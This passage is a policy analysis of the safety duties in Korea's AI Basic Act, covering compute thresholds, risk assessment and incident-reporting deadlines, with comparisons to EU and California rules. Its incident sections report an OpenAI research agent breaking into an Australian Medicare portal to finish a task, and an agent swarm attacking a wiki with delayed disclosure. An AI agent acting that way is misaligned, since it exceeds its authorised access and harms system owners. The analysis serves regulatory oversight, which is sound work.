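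If Firm B does not know Firm A's total and cannot estimate it, a fixed figure replaces the one-third test. For a model with systemic risk, the EU's term for risks specific to the most advanced models, the figure is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Firm B used 1.5 × 10^25, well above that figure, so the same modification would make Firm B a provider. Freshfields explains that the fixed figures apply only when the original total is unavailable, as does Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists them as though they were the ordinary test.

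Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that, by contrast, further training by the original provider, or by someone else on its behalf, always belongs to the life cycle of the same model, however much compute it uses. A provider therefore cannot avoid its duties by paying a contractor to do the last part of the training.

A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its own changes and the new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This resembles what BSA wants in Korea. But the FAQ describes this as a limit on documentation and mentions no similar limit on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, which are the closest European equivalent of Article 32. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the EU AI Act authoritatively.

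California's Frontier AI Transparency Act is closer to the Korean draft. Its definition of a frontier model counts the compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. It has no exception for operations that made no substantial contribution. The modified model in the example would qualify because its total is above 10^26.

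It is less clear whether Firm B is a frontier developer under California's law. The law defines a frontier developer by the compute that a person has used or intends to use in training the model, and Firm B used only 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Firm B could argue that Firm A's operations are not its own, but the state could reply that the definition of a frontier model expressly includes the original training run. Even if Firm B lost that argument, it would face the heavier duties only if its annual revenue were above $500 million.

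| Rules | How later training counts | Firm B's position in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Korea's draft safety notice | It adds to the total unless it made no substantial contribution | Full Article 32 duties, if the modification is substantial and the model meets the other two conditions |
| EU guidelines | The original provider's training stays part of the same model; another company's training matters above one third of the original compute | Normally not a provider |
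| California's law | It adds to the total | The model qualifies, but Firm B may not be a frontier developer |

The ministry could use the one-third rule to define "substantial modification", and companies could calculate in advance whether it applies, but it would not work in Korea without other changes. In the EU, Firm A's model passed the 10^25 threshold long before Firm B modified it, so Firm A already has to assess and reduce its risks. Slaughter and May note that when a modifier does become a provider, the original provider may still have to comply as well. The Korean threshold is ten times higher, and nobody has Article 32 duties for a model below it. With a one-third rule, Firm B could add up to 3 × 10^25 operations and bring the model to 1.2 × 10^26 without making either company responsible. The ministry could avoid this by applying the rule only to models that are already covered.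 For uncovered models, it could treat any later training that improves the model and takes it past 10^26 as a substantial modification.

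## What must the operator of a covered system do and submit to the ministry?

Article 32 states the developer's duties in a few lines, and most of the detail is in the draft safety notice and the non-binding safety guideline. The ministry may revise the guideline as the law, technology or risks change, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*.

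The Act does not specify what information a developer must start from, so the table's second column lists what a developer would normally need.

| Duty | What goes in | What the developer produces | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Design, training data, expected uses and likely misuse | A list of risks | The duty itself; the definition of "risk" is still in draft |
| Assess them | Test results, experience from use, expert judgement | An estimate of how likely and how severe each harm is | The duty itself; test methods are advice |
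| Mitigate them | The assessed risks | Safeguards, and evidence that they work | The duty itself, with no fixed level of acceptable risk |
| Run a risk-management system | Monitoring data, complaints, reports from deployers | People and procedures for detecting and handling incidents | The duty itself; most organisational detail is advice |
| Submit the results | Records of all the above | A filing to the ministry | The duty itself; the known deadlines come from a 2025 draft |

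Cooley adds user protection measures to the duties for these systems, but those belong to the separate rules for high-impact AI.

### Identifying the risks

According to BSA, the draft notice's definition of "risk" covers both the possibility and the severity of harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights at any point in the AI's life cycle. Developers need this definition because the Act uses the word "safety" in several provisions without defining it, which leaves the scope of the safety duties unclear (Kim and Hong, 2026, *A Legal Analysis of the Concept of Safety under Artificial Intelligence Regulation*).

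The September 2025 draft of the notice had a narrower definition that counted only "technically foreseeable" cases, according to *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), a summary by the Seoul law firm Bae, Kim & Lee. The 2026 definition that BSA quotes has no such limit. Digital Policy Alert describes the guideline as dealing with "reasonably foreseeable" risks.

Suppose thousands of people start using a general chatbot to work out their children's medicine doses. Engineers might not predict this from the model's design, so a developer could argue that it was not technically foreseeable. But anyone who had watched people use chatbots could reasonably foresee it, so the guideline's wording is the better test. Dropping the foreseeability limit would change little in practice, because a developer cannot identify a risk that nobody could have expected.

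BSA warns that the definition could discourage honest assessment. The draft treats a risk that materialises as a safety incident, which the developer must report, so a developer might list fewer risks to have less to report. But as BSA describes the draft, whether something is an incident depends on the notice's definition of risk, not the developer's list, so a developer would still have to report an unlisted danger that materialised. Even so, a developer that never looked for a danger is less likely to notice when it causes harm, so BSA's concern is a good reason to define incidents by their severity.

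### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

Article 32 does not list particular dangers, and neither do the draft clauses that BSA quotes. Baker Botts mentions bias, misuse, autonomy and transparency as risks that the drafts in the September 2025 package addressed, without linking them to Article 32 specifically. Slides by Korea's AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI, 2025), a state body within the research institute that co-issued the guideline, mention loss of control, cyber intrusion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but as general types of AI risk and not as a reading of the Act. It is unconfirmed whether the guideline's examples include these risks.

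All of these dangers fall within the draft's general definition. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon threatens life. A cyberattack threatens life if it shuts down a hospital, and privacy or property if it only steals data. Loss of control means that an AI acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. This may not hurt anyone at first, but the definition covers the *possibility* of harm, so a developer should assess the risk before any harm occurs. A large-scale accident, such as a faulty update to a model that thousands of clinics use, fits the definition most easily.

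No binding text requires a developer to examine any of these risks by name. A developer could submit a careful report on offensive language and privacy that never mentions biology, and the ministry would have to argue from the general definition that the report was incomplete. A short list of mandatory topics would make such gaps obvious and submissions easier to compare. The notice could easily include both this list and an open definition, which would cover dangers that nobody has named yet.

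### What testing does the law require?

The draft defines risk by likelihood and severity, so an assessment needs an estimate of each. The draft clauses that BSA quotes do not include a formula for combining them. A developer might estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an accident that kills 10,000 people, and also expect a fault to cause ten separate deaths every year. Both average ten deaths a year, but most people would want the developer to do more about the accident, because society would find it harder to recover from.

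Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do something harmful, is in the guideline and is therefore only advice, according to Baker Botts. Article 32 does not name any test. But a developer that ran no tests would struggle to show that it had assessed anything, and Bae, Kim & Lee report that the draft guideline covered the evidence a developer should provide with its results. In practice, a developer therefore has to do some testing, but it can choose which tests to run and how thorough to make them.

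The law does not require an outside evaluation either. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported in August that Korea had no system or procedure for verifying AI models before release. Korea AISI had evaluated 42 models, all already released. Article 12 of the Act, as reproduced in the institute's slides, assigns the institute to support safety assurance under Article 32. This role lets it help developers but does not make its approval a condition of release.

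The ministry announced its first safety evaluation of a Korean model in December 2025. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reported that Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3. The evaluation gave the ministry some practice, but scoring higher than two older models, both from 2024, would not show that a model trained with 10^26 operations was safe.

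### How much must the developer reduce the risk?

Mitigation can mean removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, limiting who can use it or delaying its release. Article 32 does not prescribe any of these measures or specify how far the risk must be reduced. Bae, Kim & Lee describe the duties in the 2025 draft as "minimum" duties to eliminate or mitigate foreseeable risks. The draft guideline for high-impact AI went further and directed operators to reduce risks "to an acceptable level".

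Under a literal reading of Article 32, a developer complies if it makes a serious risk slightly smaller. The ministry is unlikely to accept that, and it can order corrections if it finds a breach. But the article does not require a developer to hold back a model whose risks remain too high, and the ministry would normally see the results only after the developer had decided whether to release the model.

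### From design to retirement

The developer has to repeat these steps throughout the AI's life cycle. Chio, Song and colleagues, in *Guidebook to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a Korean guide to the EU's code, list the stages of that cycle as design, training, deployment, operation, updating and retirement. The Act does not set a separate task for each stage, but the risks differ enough that one assessment before release would miss many of them:

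- **Design.** The developer decides what the AI will be able to do, for example whether it can run programs or make payments, and can still rule out a dangerous function cheaply.
- **Training.** New abilities can appear as the model learns, so the developer can test saved copies along the way. It also has to protect those copies from theft.
- **Release.** The developer compares the remaining risks with the safeguards and decides who gets access.
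- **Operation and updating.** Users find ways around safeguards, and deployers connect the model to tools that the developer never tested. An update can also undo an earlier fix.
- **Retirement.** Stored copies may still be dangerous after the service closes, and customers who depend on the AI need time to replace it.

If the developer releases the model's parameters for anyone to download, it can no longer withdraw every copy. The retirement stage then has little effect, so the assessment before release matters more.

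### The risk-management system

Article 32 requires the operator to have an incident system. According to Digital Policy Alert, the guideline adds continuous monitoring, internal escalation and reporting to the authorities. Escalation means that an engineer who notices a problem knows whom to tell and how quickly someone with authority will decide what to do.

Under the 2025 drafts, as Baker Botts describes them, operators should monitor in real time, define levels of severity, stop or reverse a problematic release, and notify users where appropriate. After an incident, they should investigate the cause and update their risk register, a running list of risks and the measures against them. They should also update their safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

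Some stricter rules in the same package apply only to high-impact AI and require the operator to name a responsible manager, publish that person's contact details and keep documents for five years. Neither Baker Botts nor BSA mentions an equivalent rule for Article 32. A developer still needs someone in charge and a set of records to respond to an incident and support its submission. A company with both kinds of AI could use the same team and filing system.

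BSA asks the ministry to let companies use their existing incident procedures, such as those based on the cybersecurity framework of NIST, the American standards agency, or on the international standard ISO/IEC 27035. It argues that these procedures already cover many AI incidents, especially those involving security flaws or malicious use, and that a duplicate process would add cost without making anyone safer. Reusing them is sensible for the chain of command and record-keeping. But cybersecurity teams look for intruders, and an AI can cause harm without a break-in, for example by giving thousands of people the same dangerous advice. The developer would have to add warning signs for such harms to its existing procedure.

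Monitoring is also difficult when other companies run the AI. BSA points out that a developer may not learn of a problem in a deployer's product unless the deployer reports it. A developer can make such reports more likely by requiring them in its contracts and by giving deployers a contact who can act on them.

### Before release and inside the company

Because Article 32 covers the whole life cycle, the developer's work has to begin before release. A developer plans a training run of 10^26 operations months ahead and knows the expected total, so it makes little sense to ignore risks at the design stage and then reconstruct an assessment after the model crosses that threshold. A strict reader could still say that the article does not apply until the model reaches the threshold, which happens late in training. The draft guideline included advice on when to measure the total, according to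 Bae, Kim & Lee, but that advice is not binding.

It is less clear whether the duties apply to models used only inside a company. A laboratory that provides no AI to anyone probably falls outside the Act, but most companies that can afford such a model already sell other AI, which makes them AI business operators. Article 32 requires operators to manage the risks of AI above the threshold and does not expressly limit this duty to AI they provide to others. It could therefore be read to require a company that sells a small chatbot to meet the duties for a much larger model that only its own engineers use.

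The company could reply that it is a developer only in relation to the AI it provides. The draft transparency guideline is weak evidence against this. It exempted AI that a company uses only for internal business purposes, which would have been unnecessary if the Act never applied to internal AI. Bae, Kim & Lee mention no such exemption in the safety drafts.

Including internal models makes practical sense because a company may give its own model access to its computers, code and unreleased research, with fewer restrictions than a customer would face. Such a model could damage other people's systems before the company had sold it to anyone. The ministry could settle whether internal models are covered with one sentence in the notice, but the clauses BSA quotes do not settle it.

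### What goes to the ministry, and when?

The Act requires the developer to submit the *results* of its risk management and incident system. Bae, Kim & Lee report that the draft guideline explained how to document those results, what evidence to attach and how to submit them. A useful submission would contain at least:

- the calculation of training compute and the reasons why the AI meets the other two conditions
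- the list of risks, with an estimate of likelihood and severity for each
- the tests and their results
- the safeguards and the risk that remains with them in place
- a description of the incident system and the people who run it

The September 2025 draft already gave the developer three months to make the first submission, counted from confirmation that the AI was covered. The developer then had one month to report a material change or a new risk, and otherwise had to submit every year. It is unconfirmed whether the 2026 draft keeps these periods. The ministry shortened the deadline for the first incident report between the two drafts, so it may have changed the others too.

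The ministry does not have to approve submissions, but it will probably check at least some of them, since Baker Botts advises companies to keep their records and cooperate with verification. It could also investigate because of a filing, for example if a developer reported a severe risk and no safeguard against it.

Article 32 does not require the developer or the ministry to publish the results. The draft rules for high-impact AI, such as loan-screening programs, did require operators to post the main points of their plans on their websites, though they could leave out trade secrets.

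None of the accounts of the drafts describes a confidentiality rule for Article 32 submissions. Korea's general freedom-of-information law, the Official Information Disclosure Act, lets public bodies withhold business secrets whose release would seriously harm a company, but not information needed to protect people's lives or health from dangers posed by the company's activities. A developer therefore could not be certain that a detailed account of a dangerous ability would stay secret. That uncertainty is a reason for a specific rule, because a description of how testers got past a safeguard would also help an attacker.

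### One model from training to first submission

Suppose Firm D, a Korean company that already sells AI products, plans to train a general-purpose model using 1.5 × 10^26 operations. This example uses the submission periods in the September 2025 draft.

Firm D begins its risk work in autumn 2026, while it is still designing the model. The risks it lists are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, leaks of personal data and unfair treatment of job applicants. It decides to remove detailed laboratory instructions for dangerous viruses from the training data.

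Training starts on 4 January 2027 and runs for 120 days at a steady 1.25 × 10^24 operations a day. It passes 10^26 operations on 25 March, after 80 days, and finishes on 4 May. Firm D tests saved copies of the model during the run and finds that a late one breaks into a simulated company network in 3 of 20 attempts.

Firm D then trains the finished model to refuse such requests and adds a filter. It repeats the test, and the model fails all 20 times. A model with a true success rate of 14 per cent would still fail every attempt in about one in 20 such tests, so the result is weaker than it looks. If the model failed all of 300 attempts, Firm D could rule out a success rate above about 1 per cent with the same confidence. Neither Article 32 nor the draft clauses that BSA quotes set a number of attempts, so a submission could include a test of either size.

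On 15 June, Firm D concludes that the model also meets the conditions on technology and risk, so its first submission is due on 15 September. It releases the model on 1 September, and the ministry receives the documents two weeks later. If Firm D had waited until the day of release to make this determination, the submission would not have been due until 1 December, three months after the public began using the model.

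On 10 November, Firm D lets the model control users' computers. This is probably a material change because it creates new ways to cause harm, so Firm D has to update its submission by 10 December.

### How does this compare with the EU's code of practice?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Korea AISI's announcement of the Korean guide to the code, *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026), notes that companies that do not use the code may find it harder to prove that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to Chio and colleagues, it covers identifying and analysing these risks, deciding whether they are acceptable, reducing them and monitoring the model after release.

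These steps closely resemble those in Article 32, but the code describes each one in much more detail. The EU's AI Act also defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

| Question | Korea | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks? | Any risk to life, physical safety or fundamental rights, in the draft notice | Systemic risks. Developers must always examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation |
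| Outside evaluators? | No requirement | Generally yes, with exceptions, such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe |
| What if the risk is too high? | No express rule against release | The developer must not proceed until it has made the risk acceptable |
| Protection against theft? | Only as part of general mitigation | A separate commitment on security |
| First report on a model? | Three months after the determination, in the 2025 draft | Normally by the time of release |
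| Publication? | No requirement | Summaries, where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |

The most important difference is the code's rule on unacceptable risk, which requires a developer to decide in advance how much risk it will accept and then apply that standard to its own model. Firm D could satisfy the wording of Article 32 without setting such a limit. The timing of the report also matters, because a regulator that receives it by the time of release has a chance to react before many people depend on the model.

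Korea's draft definition is broader than the code in one respect, because it also covers smaller harms to rights. Under the code, developers consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but the focus is on harms that could spread across society. Under the Korean draft, the developer of a model that meets the three conditions would have to consider whether it leaks one person's medical history, even if that could never lead to a catastrophe.

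### How much could a developer reuse?

Many large developers already have a safety framework, a company-wide policy on dangerous abilities and the safeguards they require. They also publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and known problems. According to Chio and colleagues, the signatories to the EU code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. These companies could reuse most of their technical evidence in Korea. The framework would explain how they identify and manage risks, and the system card would supply many of the test results. A report written for the EU would be more useful than the public card because it can include details that would help attackers if published.

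Developers would still have to add to their existing documents. A framework that concentrates on catastrophes will include little about privacy or discrimination in ordinary use. A system card describes a model at release and usually has little on later changes or retirement. Developers would also need to check that their safeguards work in Korean, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it when asked in another language.

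The ministry seems to want this kind of reuse. Bae, Kim & Lee report that the draft guideline referred to EU and American standards to make compliance easier across borders, and Chio and colleagues offer their guide partly as a reference for bringing Korean rules closer to international ones. Chio and colleagues also warn that the two systems differ in definitions, application and scope. Baker Botts mentions a clause that accepts equivalent measures taken under other laws, but only for high-impact AI. A developer can copy material from its EU report, but that report may not be enough on its own.

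The list of signatories does not include Naver, LG, KT or any other large Korean developer, so they may have less existing material on systemic risk. The *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025), from the telecoms company KT's Responsible AI Center, does set out a method for finding and managing risks from development to operation, based on an analysis of the Act and of global AI governance. KT tests models against its own classification of risks, adapted to Korean conditions. This should help with rights issues and local harms that a foreign framework may miss, but a developer using such a classification would still have to check that it covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

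## When must a safety incident be reported?

The draft safety notice would require operators of covered AI to report safety incidents to the ministry in three stages. BSA quotes the relevant clauses in its comments on the draft.

### What counts as an incident?

The definition of an incident builds on the definition of "risk", which Article 2(1) describes as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm to a person's life, body or fundamental rights. BSA objects that harm to the "body" might not have to be physical. The Korean text BSA quotes refers to the "safety of life and body", which points more clearly to physical harm but does not specify how serious an injury must be.

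Article 2(4) describes two kinds of "AI-related safety incident". In the first, "a risk is actually realized", which presumably means that someone suffers the harm, as when a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose and a patient falls ill. In the second, there is "a serious harm to public safety". A faulty AI that switches off a city's traffic lights may cause such harm even if nobody has an accident.

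The harm must also result from "a malfunction of an AI or a similar cause". A model that breaks into a computer because that is the quickest way to finish its task has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, but "similar cause" is probably wide enough to include it. Misuse is harder to classify. Suppose a criminal gets a model to explain how to make a poison and then uses it. The ministry could treat the failure of the model's safeguards as a malfunction, but that reading could exempt a developer that never built any safeguards, which would be an odd result.

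### Three reports in 16 days

Article 8(3) of the draft requires three reports:

1. a report that the incident has occurred, within 24 hours of becoming aware of it
2. a report on the first response, within 7 days of the first report
3. a report on the outcome, within 15 days of the first report

The last report must give the cause, the scale of the harm, a plan to prevent a recurrence, and the follow-up measures, including removing any remaining risk.

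An operator that learns of an incident at 10 a.m. on Monday 8 March 2027 must file its first report by 10 a.m. on Tuesday. If it files that morning, the second report is due by 16 March and the third by 24 March. The operator therefore has at most 16 days after learning of the incident to explain it.

BSA lists required contents only for the final report. The first report could reasonably be very short, since the ministry mainly needs to know which AI was involved, what happened, who may be in danger and whether the AI is still running.

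### Would minor errors count?

BSA accepts that only severe incidents should be reportable and thinks the draft is clearly meant to say this, but warns that it could cover minor problems such as inaccurate output. The wording supports this warning because "serious" applies only to harm to public safety, and the definition of risk includes severity but sets no minimum level.

This is a practical problem because the rights BSA lists include the protection of a person's honour, in Article 21 of the constitution, so a chatbot that falsely calls someone a thief may have infringed a fundamental right. Suppose a model gives 50 million answers a day and one in a million contains a damaging falsehood about a real person. There would be 50 incidents and 150 reports for each day of use, and the ministry would struggle to find the dangerous incidents among them.

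BSA wants the notice to list specific harms, such as death, serious physical injury and major property damage. This list would be easy to apply, but it leaves out too much. An AI could publish a million people's medical histories without injuring anyone or destroying any property. The ministry could keep fundamental rights in the definition but require that an infringement be serious, and give examples. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights, as well as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

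### When does the clock start?

The draft does not specify when a company counts as aware of an incident, and a company may suspect one long before it can confirm it. Suppose a worrying complaint arrives on a Monday. On Wednesday, the company's records make it likely that the AI caused the harm, and on Friday of the following week, engineers reproduce the fault. Depending on which event counts, the first report could be due on Tuesday, on Thursday or on Saturday of the second week.

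BSA wants the reporting period to start only when the operator has confirmed a reportable incident. This would prevent false alarms, but it would also let the operator delay its report by investigating slowly. Starting the period at the first suspicion would cause false alarms, because large developers receive many complaints that turn out to be wrong. A reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is the best starting point of the three, provided the operator can correct its first report later without a penalty.

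BSA also complains that the draft does not make clear who has to report. If the duty falls on the developer, the 24-hour rule already gives it some protection when an incident happens at a deployer, because the 24 hours start only when the developer becomes aware of the incident. BSA asks that no operator be responsible for an incident it "could not reasonably have known about". That test could be stricter than the 24-hour rule, because a developer that ignored its complaints inbox could reasonably have known about an incident even if it was unaware of it.

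This gap could harm the public more than the developer. A deployer may know about an injury on the first day but have no duty to report it, while the developer who must report it hasn't heard about it. The notice could close the gap by requiring deployers to tell the developer promptly.

### Is 15 days long enough?

BSA's objection to the 15-day limit is stronger. Engineers may need an afternoon to find out what an AI did, and much longer to find out why. They may have to repeat the task many times and compare several versions of the model to tell whether the cause is the training data, a safeguard or a tool that a deployer added. Removing the remaining risk may then require more training and testing.

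BSA proposes that operators submit the final report "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline. An operator could then keep its investigation open for a year without being late. It would be better to keep the 15-day report but let the operator give a provisional cause and temporary measures, such as switching off the tool involved. The full explanation would then be due on a set later date. The clauses that BSA quotes do not mention extensions.

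BSA also argues that short deadlines take people away from handling an ongoing incident. This is true of a report that needs a full analysis, but much less so of a one-page notice. Korea's Network Act already gives online service providers 24 hours to report an intrusion into their systems, so a 24-hour deadline is not new to Korean companies.

### Why should the ministry hear early?

An early report can help people outside the company protect themselves. If an AI has found a weakness in a hospital's computer system, that hospital and any others that use the same software can fix it only once someone tells them. The ministry can also notice when several companies report the same kind of fault, which each might otherwise treat as a one-off.

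Without a legal duty, a company decides for itself when to disclose an incident. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed an attack by a swarm of its AI agents on a German wiki only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and argued that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing incidents in which models behave in unintended ways. The lack of a standard is a good reason to create one, which a notice with clear definitions would do.

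However, an early report to the ministry does not guarantee that victims are warned early. The clauses that BSA quotes require the operator to report to the ministry but do not mention the people or organisations the AI has harmed. For that to happen, the ministry would have to pass the warning on quickly, or the notice would have to require the operator to contact victims directly.

### How do the deadlines compare abroad?

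BSA says the 24-hour deadline is inconsistent with California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act. California normally allows 15 days from discovery and requires a report within 24 hours only if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, according to 김 (2026), in *중대 사고 시 72시간 내 보고"…美 뉴욕, 첨단 AI 기업 감독 본격화*.

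For the EU, BSA cites Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems. These are closer to Korea's high-impact AI than to the models in Korea's Article 32. For the largest general-purpose models, Article 55 of the EU's Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets specific deadlines. These deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and they apply even if the developer only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the harm. This standard is close to the "reasonable belief" that BSA mentions as one possible trigger in Korea.

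| Rules | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Korea's draft safety notice | 24 hours | 7 and 15 days after the first |
| California's frontier AI law | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None in BSA's summary |
| New York's law | 72 hours | None in 김's account |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days; 10 if the incident may have caused a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | None in BSA's summary |
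| EU code of practice (largest models) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Every 4 weeks while the incident is unresolved; a final report within 60 days of its resolution |

BSA is right that Korea's first deadline is unusually short. The code of practice, which BSA does not cite, also supports its case on the final report. The code allows 60 days after the incident ends, while the Korean draft would allow 15 days from the first report, even if the operator had not yet solved the problem.

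The Korean draft combines the shortest normal deadline, 24 hours, with a definition that sets no clear minimum severity, so a company would have to report a slander as quickly as a fatal accident. The short deadline would matter less if the definition were as narrow as California's, which generally requires a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk. The ministry could keep the 24-hour deadline for threats to life and other urgent dangers, and allow several days for other incidents.

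### The Australian portal case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages the government released to parliament.

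OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It then read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything.

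OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed the agency that runs the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

If the same agent had broken into a statistics portal of Korea's National Health Insurance Service while the draft notice was in force, the notice would have applied only if the agent's model was covered AI. The accounts of the breach do not give the model's training compute, and it is unclear whether Article 32 covers a model that a company uses only internally.

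Even if the model was covered, the break-in might not have counted as an incident. If OpenAI's findings are right, the agent did not injure anyone or expose anyone's private life, and accessing a government agency's program files does not infringe a person's fundamental rights. The ministry could argue that any intrusion into a public health system seriously harms public safety. But OpenAI would have a good case for not reporting, because the portal published statistics and the agent does not seem to have disrupted it. If the agent had opened patient records, it would have infringed the patients' privacy, and the break-in would have been reportable.

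According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*, the Korean law's safety duties exist partly because highly advanced AI might get out of control. An agent that hacks a government server to finish a research task is an early sign of that, yet the draft might not require anyone to report it because it did little damage. The ministry could fix this by making serious unauthorised access reportable even when no one is harmed. California's definition would probably not cover the case either, since it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches might apply.

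If the Korean incident was reportable, OpenAI would be the obvious company to report it, since it both developed and ran the agent. Some foreign providers must appoint a domestic representative, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists safety assurance reports among the representative's tasks. It is unclear whether these include incident reports. If they do, OpenAI would still have to give the representative the facts in time.

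If OpenAI became aware of the breach on 12 August, its three reports would have been due by 13, 20 and 28 August. It sent its email 13 days after the last deadline. The deadlines would not have shortened the 54 days between the break-in and 12 August if OpenAI did not yet know what its agent had done. Only better monitoring, by the company or by the portal, could have shortened that period.

The government was slow as well. OpenAI had emailed an address for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The agency did not confirm the weakness in its server until 15 September, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Under a 24-hour deadline in Korea, someone at the ministry would need to read reports as they arrive, including at weekends.

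## Does any Korean or foreign model qualify?

The government's position in January 2026 was that practically no model qualified. After a ministry briefing on 20 January, two days before the Act took effect, SBS reported that practically no model on the market, in Korea or abroad, met the standard for immediate regulation. Asia News Network described this as the government's belief. On the day the Act took effect, ZDNet Korea reported only that no domestic model met the test.

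None of these reports gives a compute figure for any model or explains why a particular model falls outside Article 32. The closest they come to an explanation is Vice Minister Ryu's remark, as quoted by ZDNet Korea, that no superintelligent AI "of about 10^26" operations currently exists and that even the leading global companies have not reached that level.

His sentence could mean that nobody had yet trained an AI with 10^26 operations, a claim outsiders can check at least roughly, or that no existing AI was superintelligent, which few people would have disputed. But the decree's three conditions do not mention superintelligence, so a model could meet all of them and still be far from superintelligent.

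The ministry also described the threshold as less strict than it is. It told ZDNet Korea that 10^26 is one tool for judging risk in advance, not an absolute test, and SBS reports that it also considers an AI's design goals and level of risk. That is true only of models above the threshold, because a smaller model cannot qualify under the other two conditions.

### Has any company filed?

It is unconfirmed whether any operator has submitted results under Article 32, or whether the ministry has told any operator to do so. If a company had decided on the Act's first day that its model was covered, the three-month period Eichen describes would have ended on 22 April 2026.

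The lack of a known filing is weak evidence that no model qualifies, because operators don't have to publish their results and the ministry has postponed most investigations. Companies also have a reason to wait, since the first to file would be telling a government that its model carries a risk of broad and serious harm before competitors with similar models had done so.

On 3 August 2026, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine other members of the National Assembly proposed a bill that would instead let the government designate AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports the sponsors' argument that current law has only general rules on high-impact AI and lacks an adequate safety regime for high-risk models. Article 32 is formally such a regime, so their complaint is easier to understand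 if nobody has yet applied it to an existing model.

### How large are the Korean models?

Epoch AI, an American non-profit research institute, keeps a database of AI models and marks some of them as notable. In April 2026, ZDNet Korea (2026) counted eight Korean models on that list:

- LG AI Research: K-EXAONE, EXAONE 4.0, EXAONE Deep and EXAONE Path 2.0
- SK Telecom: A.X K1
- Upstage: Solar Open 100B
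- Naver Cloud: HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think
- NC AI: VAETKI

A model can be on the list without being close to 10^26. EXAONE Path, for example, analyses tissue images for pathologists.

The article names the models but doesn't give their active parameters, training tokens or compute. The total parameter count still gives an upper limit on compute, because using it in the standard formula instead of the active count can only raise the result. The table assumes 20 trillion training tokens, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1, its large 2024 model. The total parameter count for K-EXAONE comes from ZDNet Korea (2026), and the others come from the model names.

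| Model | Total parameters | Ceiling at 20 trillion tokens | Share of 10^26 | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | 236 billion | 2.8 × 10^25 | 28% | 71 trillion |
| Solar Open 100B | 100 billion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 12% | 167 trillion |
| EXAONE 4.0, EXAONE Deep, HyperCLOVA X SEED Think (each) | 32 billion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 4% | 521 trillion |
| A.X K1 | Not given in either article | – | – | – |

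K-EXAONE would have needed at least 71 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, or about 710 trillion if it uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token. The smaller models are even further from the threshold.

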